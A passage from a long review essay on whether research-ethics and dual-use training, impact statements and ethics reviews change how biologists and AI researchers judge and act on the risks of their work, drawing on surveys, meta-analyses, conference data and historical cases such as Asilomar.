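The American Association for the Advancement of Science and the National Research Council did ask about conduct in a survey sent to 10,000 of the association's members in the life sciences. About a fifth replied, and 15% of those, or 260 people, said that concerns about dual use had led them to change their behaviour, for example in how they designed research, whom they worked with or what they communicated. If none of the members who didn't reply had changed their behaviour, the share among everyone contacted would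 be 2.6%. The survey also cannot show whether teaching contributed to the changes.

### A survey of researchers against their own standard

In *Unmet Expectations* (2025), Greene, Relman and Palmer asked biologists how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider various risks, and how often they did so themselves. The participants all worked at one prestigious American university and manipulated DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Of the 347 people contacted in early 2022, 183 responded. The team discarded 56 responses from people who rushed or failed an attention check, which left 127, mostly from postdocs and graduate students.

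To keep the survey short, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one set of questions. Thirty-five people received questions about laboratory accidents, 37 about deliberate misuse of biological material, 33 about releasing information that others could misuse, and 22 about other matters. The table combines faculty with the other participants.

| | Laboratory accidents | Deliberate misuse | Release of information |
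|---|---|---|---|
| Had formal training on the risk | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| Felt at least slightly responsible, unofficially, for considering it | 71% | 82% | 93% |
| Considered it at least as often as they thought a typical scientist should | 7 of 25 | 2 of 31 | 8 of 28 |

Most participants accepted responsibility but did not meet the modest standard they had set. Nearly all of them thought a typical researcher should consider each risk at least once a year, but the most common answer among non-faculty was that they had never, or almost never, considered deliberate misuse or the release of information in connection with their laboratory.

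Each group was so small that the 13% with training on misuse were only four or five people, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The gap between 13% and 70% is still much too wide to be due to chance. Differences between faculty and others are far less certain, because only six or seven faculty members answered each version of the question about their own standard. Greene and colleagues also conclude that participants met their standard more often for accidents than for the other two risks, but the counts clearly support only the difference between accidents and deliberate misuse.

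The survey also asked how much harm each laboratory could do if its members were careless, and 71 of 91 answers were "no harm at all" or "a small amount". Many of these people may have been right, since almost all worked at the lower biosafety levels, with microbes that pose limited danger. But research can produce dangerous information without using a dangerous microbe. Greene and colleagues give the examples of gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, and computer models of viruses. Participants may also have had a narrow idea of harm. Of 17 people who saw a list of possible targets, 82% had considered harm to the public, but far fewer had considered harm to crops, farm animals or materials.

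Someone whose laboratory work is low-risk might reasonably think about misuse less often than a typical colleague should. But this can't excuse most of the participants unless they were unusual for their field, because most people's work can't be safer than what is typical in their field. It seems more likely that they set a respectable standard because doing so took little effort, and were then too busy with other things to meet it.

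Their answers about careers support this. Only seven participants thought career pressures encouraged scientists to consider any of the risks, and most thought the pressures discouraged it. On a five-point scale, participants also rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 during design and 3.3 during writing and publication, when a researcher may have years of work to lose.

These findings all come from one university, and Greene and colleagues suspect that the researchers who didn't respond to the survey were less engaged with these risks than those who did. If so, the survey overstates how much attention biologists pay to them.

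### Lack of information, or reasons not to apply it

The Swiss Academy of Sciences held discussions with 46 scientists, and the results support both explanations. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report that researchers who handled harmful pathogens already considered misuse when designing experiments, as did some synthetic biologists. Participants thought awareness was low in other fields, and graduate students said their courses had never covered the subject.

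But most participants also had reasons for thinking the risk was very low. They pointed out that research had been misused on a large scale only once, in the anthrax letters. They also said terrorists would hardly need advanced biotechnology when they could find natural pathogens in the environment or in hospitals. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected misuse.

Some of these reasons are good. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) argues that fears about misuse of synthetic biology are exaggerated, partly because much laboratory skill comes only from practice and teamwork. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, tried to develop biological weapons and failed. A biologist who knows this and worries little may be better informed than one who worries a lot. Even a low probability of misuse matters, though, because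 the harm could be very large. Some of the Swiss scientists worried about secret state programmes, which could have the skills and staff that a cult lacks.

The figures from Greene and colleagues allow a rough test of the two explanations. If lack of training were the main obstacle, people should come closest to their own standard on the risk they had learned most about. But they met it about as rarely for accidents, on which 70% had training, as for the release of information, on which 7% did. The test is crude because the groups were small and training may raise people's standards along with their practice. Participants did think about accidents more often than about the other risks. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a course would close most of the gap between people's standards and their practice.

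Lack of information is a good explanation for why so few biologists had heard of the mousepox experiment, but a poorer one for how they behave once they know about such things. Workshop participants likewise told the National Research Council that many scientists who understood the concept of dual use did not feel it was relevant to them. A course that only supplies facts will probably not persuade these scientists. A course that addresses their reasons might persuade them, although the teachers would have to accept that some of those reasons are correct.

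### Whose responsibility is it?

The Swiss academy had planned to write a code of conduct, but most participants doubted it would be useful, and most also questioned the value of national regulations. Almost all preferred discussion and raising awareness, so the academy published a brochure instead. Scientists may favor education partly because it requires little effort from them.

Marris and colleagues object that dual-use education puts too much responsibility on scientists and neglects the institutions and political decisions that shape research. They also think that the wider debate's focus on malicious outsiders draws attention away from state and military laboratories. Investigators attributed the anthrax letters, for example, to Bruce Ivins, a biologist who worked for the US Department of Defense. In interviews that Marris and colleagues cite, British researchers were much more willing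 to help with biosecurity if others saw them as guardians rather than dupes.

Supporters of education can reply that they never meant it to replace government action. When the treaty's members endorsed codes of conduct in 2005, they stated that states had the main responsibility for carrying out the treaty, and that codes should work alongside national laws. Individual scientists are also sometimes the only people who can notice a problem. A committee reviewing a plan for a mouse contraceptive could easily have failed to foresee a deadlier virus, but the researchers saw the mice die. Even Marris and colleagues accept that education is worthwhile as part of a larger strategy.

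The reply is sound in principle, but much of the larger strategy is missing. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* found no specific requirement for bioethics training in the American rules on the most dangerous microbes and toxins, although official plans had included such training. Governments have not put much money into education either. Millett and colleagues examined biological security projects worth over $1.6 billion that members of the Global Partnership, an international programme against weapons of mass destruction, funded between 2017 and 2022. Only seven projects, worth less than $4 million in total, focused mainly on teaching students or young professionals about dual use and responsible science. (Dando and his co-authors work in biosecurity education, so they have an interest in seeing it better funded.)

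Institutions could also make it easier for researchers to act on what they learn. Some of the Swiss scientists suggested that funders award extra money to researchers who investigate the biosecurity risks of their own projects. Greene and colleagues recommend quick checklists such as the one in *Dual-Use Quickscan*, a web-based tool for assessing a project's dual-use potential. They expect most projects to pass easily and a small fraction to need closer attention. A funder could ask for the checklist with the grant application, before the researcher has any results to lose.

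## What research ethics courses change

Courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) are the best-measured attempt to change how scientists judge the ethics of their own work, largely because many American scientists have to take them. In 1989 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began to require this training for graduate students and postdocs on its training awards, according to *Promoting Integrity in Research through Education*. CITI Program, an online course provider, says in *Responsible Conduct of Research (RCR)* that NIH now requires instruction at every career stage and at least once every four years. The National Science Foundation requires it for everyone on its grants, from undergraduates to senior faculty, according to the University of Oregon. Evaluators of RCR courses have therefore had far more students to test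 than anyone who teaches biologists how their work could be misused.

A typical course covers the treatment of human and animal subjects, authorship, intellectual property, supervision and data handling. Some students click through an online module alone, while others spend two days on role play and discussion. Michael Kalichman, a specialist in research ethics teaching, points out that the federal rules specify topics and hours but don't tie them to the results the teaching should achieve. At many institutions the NIH requirement has become a box-ticking exercise, according to *Developing, implementing, and transferring a faculty-led RCR training program* (2025). With no agreed goal, evaluators have measured whatever they thought a course should change, from knowledge of the rules to general moral reasoning.

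### How large the effects are

*A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 evaluations and found a modest benefit. A later review by co-author Michael Mumford, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Responsible Conduct of Research Training* (2017), reports that the evaluations covered 3,041 people, mostly doctoral students, and that the average effect size was 0.42. Most of the evaluations measured moral reasoning with general tests such as the Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and weigh reasons for acting one way or another. People score higher if they put principles ahead of self-interest and convention.

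To see what an effect of about this size means, suppose that untrained researchers average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. At an effect size of 0.5, trained researchers average 65. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained researcher does better than 69% of untrained researchers. The groups still overlap a great deal. In a random pair of one trained and one untrained researcher, the trained one would score higher only 64% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

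A larger meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues (2017) covered 66 studies. *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* (Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues, 2022) reports its average effect sizes as 0.78 for knowledge, 0.39 for moral reasoning and 0.25 for moral judgement. With an effect of 0.78, the average trained person scores above 78% of untrained people; with an effect of 0.25, they score above 60%. Also in 2017, Todd and colleagues compared online and face-to-face teaching in 66 studies, covering 106 courses and 10,069 participants. The two teams shared four members, including Mumford, and probably analysed the same 66 studies, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

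Katsarov and colleagues also did a meta-analysis. They left out professional ethics courses that had little to do with research, such as some for nurses, and courses that dealt only with plagiarism. This left 30 studies with 75 effect sizes. The average effect was 0.55 in peer-reviewed studies and 0.50 in unpublished ones, so there is little sign that evaluators withheld poor results. For judgement, however, the pattern of results suggested that three studies with weaker effects were missing, and adjusting for them gave an average of 0.33.

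In Katsarov and colleagues' analysis, knowledge and behaviour improved most, while attitudes, judgement and sensitivity (noticing that a situation raises an ethical problem) improved less. The behaviour measures included planned behaviour, people's confidence in their own ability to act well and, in one study, how carelessly people filled in a questionnaire. The result for behaviour is less impressive than it sounds, because few scientists would describe any of these as research conduct.

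None of the 30 studies found a significant change on the Defining Issues Test, even when the same course had large effects on other outcomes. The earlier average of 0.42 came mostly from similar tests, but it covered a broader range of ethics courses. RCR courses seem to improve people's answers to questions about research without much changing how they reason about morality in general.

Even the improved answers may partly reflect weak study designs. Katsarov and colleagues found that studies without a control group tended to report larger effects, especially on knowledge, as did studies of knowledge with low response rates. The tests are also often of unknown quality. In *How is the Impact of Responsible Conduct of Research Education Evaluated?* (2026), van Loon, Crean and colleagues examined 162 articles and consulted experts. They found only 15 tests of research conduct with any published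 evidence that they measure what they are supposed to, and the evidence was strong for only three of them.

### Which courses work better

Katsarov and colleagues set out to check the advice that earlier reviews had given to teachers, and much of it did not hold up.

| Feature of the course | Earlier reviews | Katsarov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | Helped | Helped most when students imagined dealing with the problem themselves |
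| Length | Over 9 hours was best (2009), or under 8 hours (Watts and colleagues) | Over 5 hours was better overall, but length made no difference to knowledge or judgement taken separately |
| Online or face to face | A mixture was best (Todd and colleagues) | A mixture had no advantage, though few courses used one |
| Rules and guidelines | Helped | Helped knowledge, but courses that left them out did better overall |
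| Repeated practice | Helped | Made no difference |
| Students from several disciplines | Did harm | Made no difference |

Findings on course length may contradict each other because they mix different outcomes. Short courses often test knowledge, because facts are easy to teach in an afternoon, and scores on these tests rise a lot. Longer courses more often try to improve judgement, which is harder to change. A review that averages the two kinds of test will make short courses look better, even if the extra hours in longer courses do no harm.

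Todd and colleagues similarly found that the best format depended on the content. Online teaching worked best when it covered only the rules researchers must follow, while methods for thinking through a problem were best taught in person.

The reviews agree most about how to use cases. Antes and colleagues found that successful courses were interactive and let students practise on realistic problems, and Katsarov and colleagues found that a practical emphasis best predicted success. They distinguish this emphasis from ordinary case discussion, which many teachers regard as the gold standard. Students in those discussions debate what somebody else should have done. In the more effective courses, they worked out what they would do themselves, and dealt with the emotions and pressures involved as well as the principles.

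The finding about rules is more surprising. Katsarov and colleagues suggest that students resist conclusions they have not reached for themselves, or stop thinking once they have the official answer. Rappert and Dando held back their own views in the biosecurity seminars for a similar reason.

Teachers should treat most of these findings as leads to follow up. Katsarov and colleagues chose their final statistical models from hundreds of candidates, and each one they chose explained at least 95% of the differences between studies. Trying that many models on only 75 effect sizes is likely to turn up some chance patterns. The benefit of practical courses for judgement is more credible, because the team registered that prediction before coding the studies. They also predicted, wrongly, that such courses would have no advantage for knowledge.

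### Ordinary courses, and possible harm

Many of the courses evaluated in the 2009 meta-analysis were specially funded and may have been better than routine ones. In *Evaluating the effects that existing instruction on responsible conduct of research has...*, Antes, Wang and colleagues (2010) therefore went on to study existing courses. They contacted more than 200 instructors at 21 American research universities and medical schools. Forty enrolled their courses, and 173 participants completed the test.

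The test presented an ethical problem in the participant's own field and then a series of events. For each event, participants picked two of 8 to 12 possible responses, some more ethical than others. Their choices were no better after the course than before, with an average effect of −0.08, and decisions about the business side of research, such as bidding for contracts, became less ethical. Participants paid more attention to the situation and to their own motives but were less inclined to seek help or consider other people's perspectives. They also became more willing to endorse deception, retaliation and avoiding personal responsibility.

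Antes and colleagues suggest that the courses may have made students overconfident or taught them to avoid ethical problems instead of dealing with them. Students may instead have grown tired of a long test and answered carelessly the second time. That would not explain why some scores improved, but with so many scores, a few were likely to rise or fall by chance. The study is better evidence that ordinary courses achieve little than that they do harm. Only about four people per course took part, but instructors who volunteer for an evaluation are presumably more confident in their teaching than those who decline, which should have made the results look better.

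A different intervention may also have done harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its main hypothesis. Questionable practices, such as reporting only the analyses that worked, fall short of fraud. The intervention seemed, if anything, to encourage people to rationalise them.

Mumford's own programme at Oklahoma has produced far better results. About 600 students a year attend two days of cases and role play, where they learn to question their judgement, forecast the consequences of a decision and consider everyone it affects. In *A sensemaking approach to ethics training for scientists*, Mumford, Connelly and colleagues tested an early version on 59 doctoral students. Across the programme's early evaluations, Mumford reports an average effect of 0.91 on ethical decisions, which would put the average trained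 student above 82% of the untrained.

The Oklahoma team used the same kind of test that had shown no improvement in ordinary courses, so an easy test cannot explain the difference. But the team also designed the test, and it gives higher scores to students who use the strategies taught in the team's course. The students may have learned to make better decisions, or they may have learned what the designers consider a good answer. An evaluation by outsiders, using a test the designers had never seen, would be much more convincing.

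Mumford also cites changes at the university after the programme began. The graduate dean received fewer false complaints of misconduct and heard about serious cases sooner, and the people reporting them were doctoral students who had taken the course. The fact that they had taken the course means little, because every student with a stipend had to take it. The other two changes are more interesting because they concern real events, but Mumford gives no numbers and no comparison with other universities.

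### Months later, at work

Few evaluators have followed up with their students later. Relias Media's *Interventions Aim to Promote Ethical Research Practices* reports that after a one-hour session on questionable research practices, participants judged the practices more unethical than before. A month later, their ratings had fallen to between the original level and the level one week after the session. Sacco, one of the researchers, was encouraged that such a short session had any lasting effect and hoped that several sessions would do more.

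The Oklahoma programme has a longer follow-up. Researchers asked three groups to think aloud about ethical problems: students who had taken the course six months earlier, students who had not, and professors who had not. The trained students thought more about other people's perspectives and planned for things going wrong. The untrained students and the professors relied more on experience and personal values. Mumford takes this as evidence that the course gave students a better way of thinking, and that the change lasted. The change probably did last, although the groups may have differed before the course. It is less clear that the trained students' way of thinking was better, because the professors, who were experienced scientists, reasoned much as the untrained students did.

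A study from Washington University in St. Louis also looked at transfer of learning, which means applying what a course taught in a different setting, such as daily work. *Effects of a Novel Responsible Conduct of Research Training Program and Learning* (2026) followed three cohorts of doctoral students in biology and biomedicine. Their course taught five strategies for professional decisions, which the National Academies' *Creative Approaches to RCR* (2023) lists as seeking help, managing emotions, anticipating consequences, recognising rules and context, and testing assumptions and motives.

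The first cohort, of 109 students, took the original course. The two later cohorts, with 195 students in total, took a version revised to be more culturally inclusive and scored higher on decision-making. That comparison was between students from different years, so the next part of the study was stronger, because students were randomly assigned to receive extra help. For five months after the course, some students in the later cohorts did a monthly exercise in which they described a recent problem at work, what they had done about it and which strategies they planned to use in future.

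The exercise did not increase how often students said they used the strategies. This is discouraging because students who had just spent five months writing about their good intentions had strong reason to say they had acted on them. Most of the 11 students interviewed nevertheless said the exercise had made them more reflective, so it would have looked successful if the interviews had been the only evidence.

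Students who had scored poorly before the course still scored higher six months after it. Some of this gain would probably have occurred without any teaching, because people who do unusually badly on a test have often been unlucky and tend to do better next time. If luck accounts for 30% of the variation in scores, students who score 10 points below average will score, on average, only 7 points below on a second test, even if they have learned nothing. This 3-point gain would not fade over six months, because it does not come from learning.

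Nearly all this research relies on self-reports and tests instead of measuring conduct. Mumford explains that evaluators avoid measuring real misconduct because it is rare and because watching for it raises ethical problems. Rarity alone is a serious obstacle. If 1% of researchers committed serious misconduct each year and a course halved that figure, a one-year trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if every case were discovered. The 26 evaluations in the 2009 meta-analysis had, in total, about a third as many participants as that trial would need.

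### From research ethics to risk

Most of what courses in the responsible conduct of research (RCR) teach has a right answer, or at least an accepted one. Researchers must not invent data, and they need consent from the people they experiment on. One knowledge test includes a question about which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a paper. But nobody can mark a biologist's prediction about whether a new technique will help someone build a weapon in ten years, and often no rule covers what the biologist should do about that risk.

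Scores for moral judgement don't measure whether a person's view of a danger is accurate. Evaluators give higher marks to people who justify their choices with principles such as preventing harm. A scientist who argued soundly from that principle but overestimated the chance of harm a hundredfold would score as well as a colleague who had the probability right.

The Oklahoma and Washington University courses both teach students to forecast consequences and test assumptions, which is more relevant to beliefs about risk. Mumford reports an average effect of about 0.7 on the use of such strategies. In related experiments, trained judges rated the quality of students' forecasts, but no one could check the forecasts against real outcomes because the cases were exercises. A student may learn to list more consequences without getting better at telling which are likely.

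The lack of rules about misuse may be less of a handicap for teachers than it seems, if Katsarov and colleagues are right that guidelines help people learn facts and little else. Teachers would have to present a hard case and let researchers work out what they would do, as the more successful RCR courses already do. But overconfidence could be a worse problem than it is in courses on fraud, because people who wrongly feel immune to fraud can still check a decision against the rules, while researchers who feel qualified to judge catastrophic risks after a short course have much less to check against.

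A modest change in attitudes might be enough to make a scientist leave an undeserving colleague off a list of authors, but not to make them give up a dangerous line of research, which can be a much bigger sacrifice.

RCR training is also unlikely to improve judgements about misuse as a side effect. The courses did not measurably change people's general moral reasoning, and the Washington University students did not report using their strategies more at work even after five months of prompting. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* found that 25 programmes had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness, so teaching that works for one group of students may not work for another. Funders who want scientists to think harder about catastrophic harm will have to pay for teaching about it or ask scientists about it directly, as some AI conferences did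 when they required authors to describe the possible harms of their papers.

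## Making AI researchers write down possible harms

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every submitted paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The instructions were brief. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that authors had to cover ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The conference received over 9,000 papers that year, so the rule applied to thousands of researchers, many of whom would probably never have signed up for an ethics course.

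The conference gave researchers little reason to write a good statement. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers doing theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. But the conference allowed papers to be rejected on ethical grounds, so researchers might have worried that describing a serious danger would draw attention to it.

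### Short statements about familiar harms

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The median length was 138 words. About 10% of papers opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, covered misuse, fairness and energy use in 4,337 words. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. Three quarters of the theory papers also included a statement, although the rules suggested they could opt out.

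Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Words meaning "positive" appeared an average of 4.6 times per statement, and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times. This count is crude because it misses benefits described in other terms. Some of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read mentioned no harm at all. Others added one at the end, for example that the paper's method, like any of its kind, might have military uses. Authors may have focused on benefits partly out of habit. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), research funders also ask applicants about impact, in wording that tends to focus on benefits.

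Researchers in the field were already discussing most of the harms. Of the 300 statements, 24% mentioned bias or fairness, 19% privacy and 6% effects on work. Efficiency was the most common subject, at 30%, but authors usually presented it as a benefit. Nanayakkara and colleagues list eleven types of impact, none of which concerns a catastrophe. An author could fully meet the requirement by repeating worries that other researchers had already voiced, without learning anything about their own paper.

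*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and over 75% believed reviewers had ignored it. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said having to think about impact was the most valuable part. The survey spread through social media and mailing lists, so it may have attracted people with strong opinions either way.

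### From statement to checklist

The next year's organisers dropped the compulsory statement. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility. The new checklist covered many aspects of responsible research and included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. "No" was an acceptable answer. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page.

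Most authors stopped writing impact statements in 2021. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers, compared with about 90% the year before. They searched for key phrases, then checked just twelve of the papers that had none and found no discussions the search had missed. Even if a fifth of the papers without those phrases discussed societal impact, the true share would be about 46%. So at least half of the 2020 statements were probably written only because of the rule, though the new page limit may also have discouraged some authors in 2021.

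The authors who carried on rarely proposed ways to reduce harm, though they might be expected to be the most thoughtful. In a random sample of 231 of their statements, 11% included a proposal, and authors had put one into practice in only five papers (2.2%). Many authors blamed potential harm on malicious users, biased data or careless deployment, or left the problem to practitioners and future research. This was sometimes reasonable, since someone who improves a general mathematical method can't control what others do with it.

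NeurIPS still uses a checklist. The version reproduced in *IGNITE Tokamak World Model Architecture* (2026) requires authors to answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and to justify the answer in one or two sentences. Organisers reject any paper that lacks the checklist, but a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. *ARA* (2026), a paper about using AI to assess whether research is reproducible, answers "yes" to the question on impact and summarises the benefits and drawbacks in two sentences. A reader can't tell from the checklist alone whether those sentences sum up a careful discussion or are all the thought that anyone gave the matter.

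*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists lead researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. It suggests collecting the statements a week early, with the abstracts, but by then most experiments are finished. Computer security conferences enforce their rules more strictly. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) compares six of them. All six can reject a paper for breaking their ethics requirements, but none requires every author to discuss misuse.

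### What authors do when a reviewer objects

NeurIPS reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics specialists to examine. Bengio, Raji and colleagues describe these reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*. In 2021 reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, and authors replied to 31% of the specialists' reviews. The organisers required specific changes to eight papers before accepting them all. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not have fixed the problem in time.

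Which papers were flagged depended largely on who reviewed them. Two separate groups of reviewers assessed 882 of the submissions. One group flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Many flags were also mistaken. When two specialists examined a flagged paper, neither saw an ethical problem about 35% of the time.

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) looked at what authors did once reviewers no longer had power over them. They studied papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn. They found later public versions of 446 of these papers and compared them with the originals.

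| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Changes to methods and procedures included obtaining consent, removing identifying details and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection.

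This is unusually good evidence because it does not depend on what researchers say about themselves. The 17% may be too low, though. If flags were mistaken as often as at NeurIPS, only about 288 of the papers had a real problem, and up to 26% of their authors may have dealt with it. The figures also leave out authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. But some authors would have changed their methods anyway, and the study has no comparison group of unflagged papers to show how many.

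### Stanford's review before the money arrives

Researchers have usually collected their data and run their experiments by the time a conference reviewer objects. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, when researchers apply for a grant from one of the university's AI funding programmes. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works.

Applicants write a page or more about the risks their project poses to society, groups within it and the wider world. They also set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how the project's design follows them. The organisers added this second part after early applicants named risks and then argued that those risks were unlikely. The funding programme first chooses proposals on merit. At least two panel members then comment on each proposal, one from a related field and another with a different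 perspective, such as a philosopher or an anthropologist. If the panel has concerns, the researchers have to respond before they receive any money.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. For 26 of the small grants, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. One large-grant team, which was building AI tutors, had to explain how the software would avoid neglecting the students most likely to drop out, and promised to work with specialists in educational equity.

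Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. If it had no influence on the projects that didn't respond, the figure for all 35 would be about 38%. Interviews with 16 researchers suggest that the influence was often slight. Four could name a specific change, and one of them was considering making privacy the main subject of the research. Six more expected the review to shape their project later. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure anyone's attitudes before the review, and a few of the researchers had applied partly because of it, so they may have been more interested in ethics than most researchers.

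The effects of writing the statement and reading the panel's comments are hard to separate because every researcher did both. Having to respond to the panel seems to have added little. Of the researchers who had to respond, 67% reported an influence on their design, compared with at least half of those who only wrote a statement and read the comments. But the two groups differed, because the panel asked for responses on the projects that worried it most.

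Knowing that someone will read the statement may matter more than how long it takes to write. One engineer said the team spent two hours thinking up bad uses of its technology because it didn't want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. Many NeurIPS authors spent about as long on their statements, but most of those surveyed thought reviewers ignored the statements.

The review helped less with judging how serious a risk was. A medical researcher said the hard part was working out how important a particular concern is and whether the benefits outweigh it, and that the process had not really helped with either.

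### A drug company tests its own software

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to speak about how someone might misuse drug-discovery AI. "The thought had never previously struck us," its researchers later wrote, as quoted in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Yet they had already worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *When All Research Is Dual Use*.

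To prepare the talk, they tested on a computer whether their software could suggest harmful chemicals, and its suggestions included known chemical weapons. They made none of the substances. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that two members of the team, Sean Ekins and Fabio Urbina, were uncomfortable with the result and wondered whether they had crossed an ethical line just by running the test. They decided not to go any further. The team then gave the talk, published a warning and briefed the White House's science office. It also recommended limits on access to such software and better ethical training for students, especially in computing.

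The researchers said they had never considered misuse but came to feel responsible for warning others about it. Their public actions are stronger evidence of this change than a survey answer could be, but they do not show whether the company's everyday research changed.

The test is weaker evidence of how likely misuse is. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, responded that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. A vivid demonstration can also make a danger seem more probable, through the availability heuristic.

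The conference invitation may have mattered as much as the test. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, a paper about the conference, reports that speakers often feel encouraged to think about misuse of their work before they arrive. Ekins and Urbina must have thought of the danger before they could test for it. The test then gave them a sense of how easy misuse might be, and Urbina found it "a little surreal" that the process was so similar to the company's normal work. Asking researchers how their work could be misused is also much easier and safer than running a demonstration. One British programme for AI start-ups asks every company in its first weeks how others might misuse its technology, according to Chemistry World.

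The researchers complained that considering misuse "is not even required for machine learning research". NeurIPS had introduced its rule in 2020, but it did not apply to scientists who published elsewhere. The rule might not have helped them much anyway. Liu and colleagues found a 2021 NeurIPS paper whose authors mentioned that their work could aid the development of biochemical weapons, but researchers can write such a sentence without finding out whether it is true.

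### Teaching students about harms

The drug discovery team blamed its oversight partly on a lack of training. According to Issues in Science and Technology, good intentions and better training may not be enough, because the social setting in which scientists work also matters. Evaluations of recent AI courses do little to settle whether better training is enough.

In *The World of AI* (2025), first-year engineering students' average score for responsibility and safeguards rose from 5.9 to 8.5. But the first score came from two multiple-choice questions and the second from a final presentation, so the rise may reflect the difference between the tests. *Computational Thinking with Computer Vision* (2025) used the same questions throughout an introductory computer science course and found that awareness of AI ethics increased. This is better evidence, although the course team wrote the ethics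 questions, and students may have learned which answers their teachers hoped for.

Other evaluations asked students how they felt. Students who took the course in *Teaching Probabilistic Machine Learning in the Liberal Arts* (2025) rated it favourably in a survey that asked, among other things, whether they felt better prepared to join public conversations about AI. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) compared students' confidence in the first and thirteenth weeks. It covered one class, had no control group, and describes its results as preliminary. Confidence is a doubtful measure of success because ethics teaching may leave students overconfident.

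Project courses would be a good place to test whether writing, comments or a demonstration does most to change what researchers do. Every student could submit a project plan, and the instructor could randomly assign each student to write about possible harms, receive comments from a specialist, watch a safe demonstration of misuse or do none of these. Someone who didn't know which group each student was in could compare the finished projects with the plans, much as Nishi and colleagues compared papers. The instructor could also ask students to estimate how likely and how severe each harm was, and have specialists check whether the estimates had become more reasonable.

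## Gene splicing in the 1970s and bird flu experiments after 2011

In two long public disputes, biologists left letters, votes and memoirs that show how they judged the danger of their own experiments. In the 1970s, researchers who had just learned to splice genes from one species into another became alarmed and paused part of the work, but within about four years most had stopped worrying. Since 2011, researchers have argued over experiments that help bird flu spread between mammals, and the two sides have not come close to agreeing.

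### Pollack's call to Berg

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about her next project. She planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned her supervisor, the biochemist Paul Berg, to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, because a virus in everyday laboratory use might turn out to cause cancer in people. (Fredrickson directed NIH from 1975 to 1981.)

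Berg listened politely but saw no reason for alarm, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. Many laboratory workers had handled SV40 without ill effects, and it had contaminated early polio vaccine without apparent harm. But he kept asking other people. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that he and about eighty others at a summer school in Sicily discussed the hazards over beer until midnight. He also visited virologists at NIH. One of them, Andrew Lewis, remembered Berg admitting that some scientists saw a line that nobody should cross until they knew more. That autumn Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*.

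Berg seems to have gone from thinking the experiment was safe to thinking he could not be sure, though no new result had shown that it was dangerous. That doubt was enough to stop him because the possible harm was cancer that spread like an infection.

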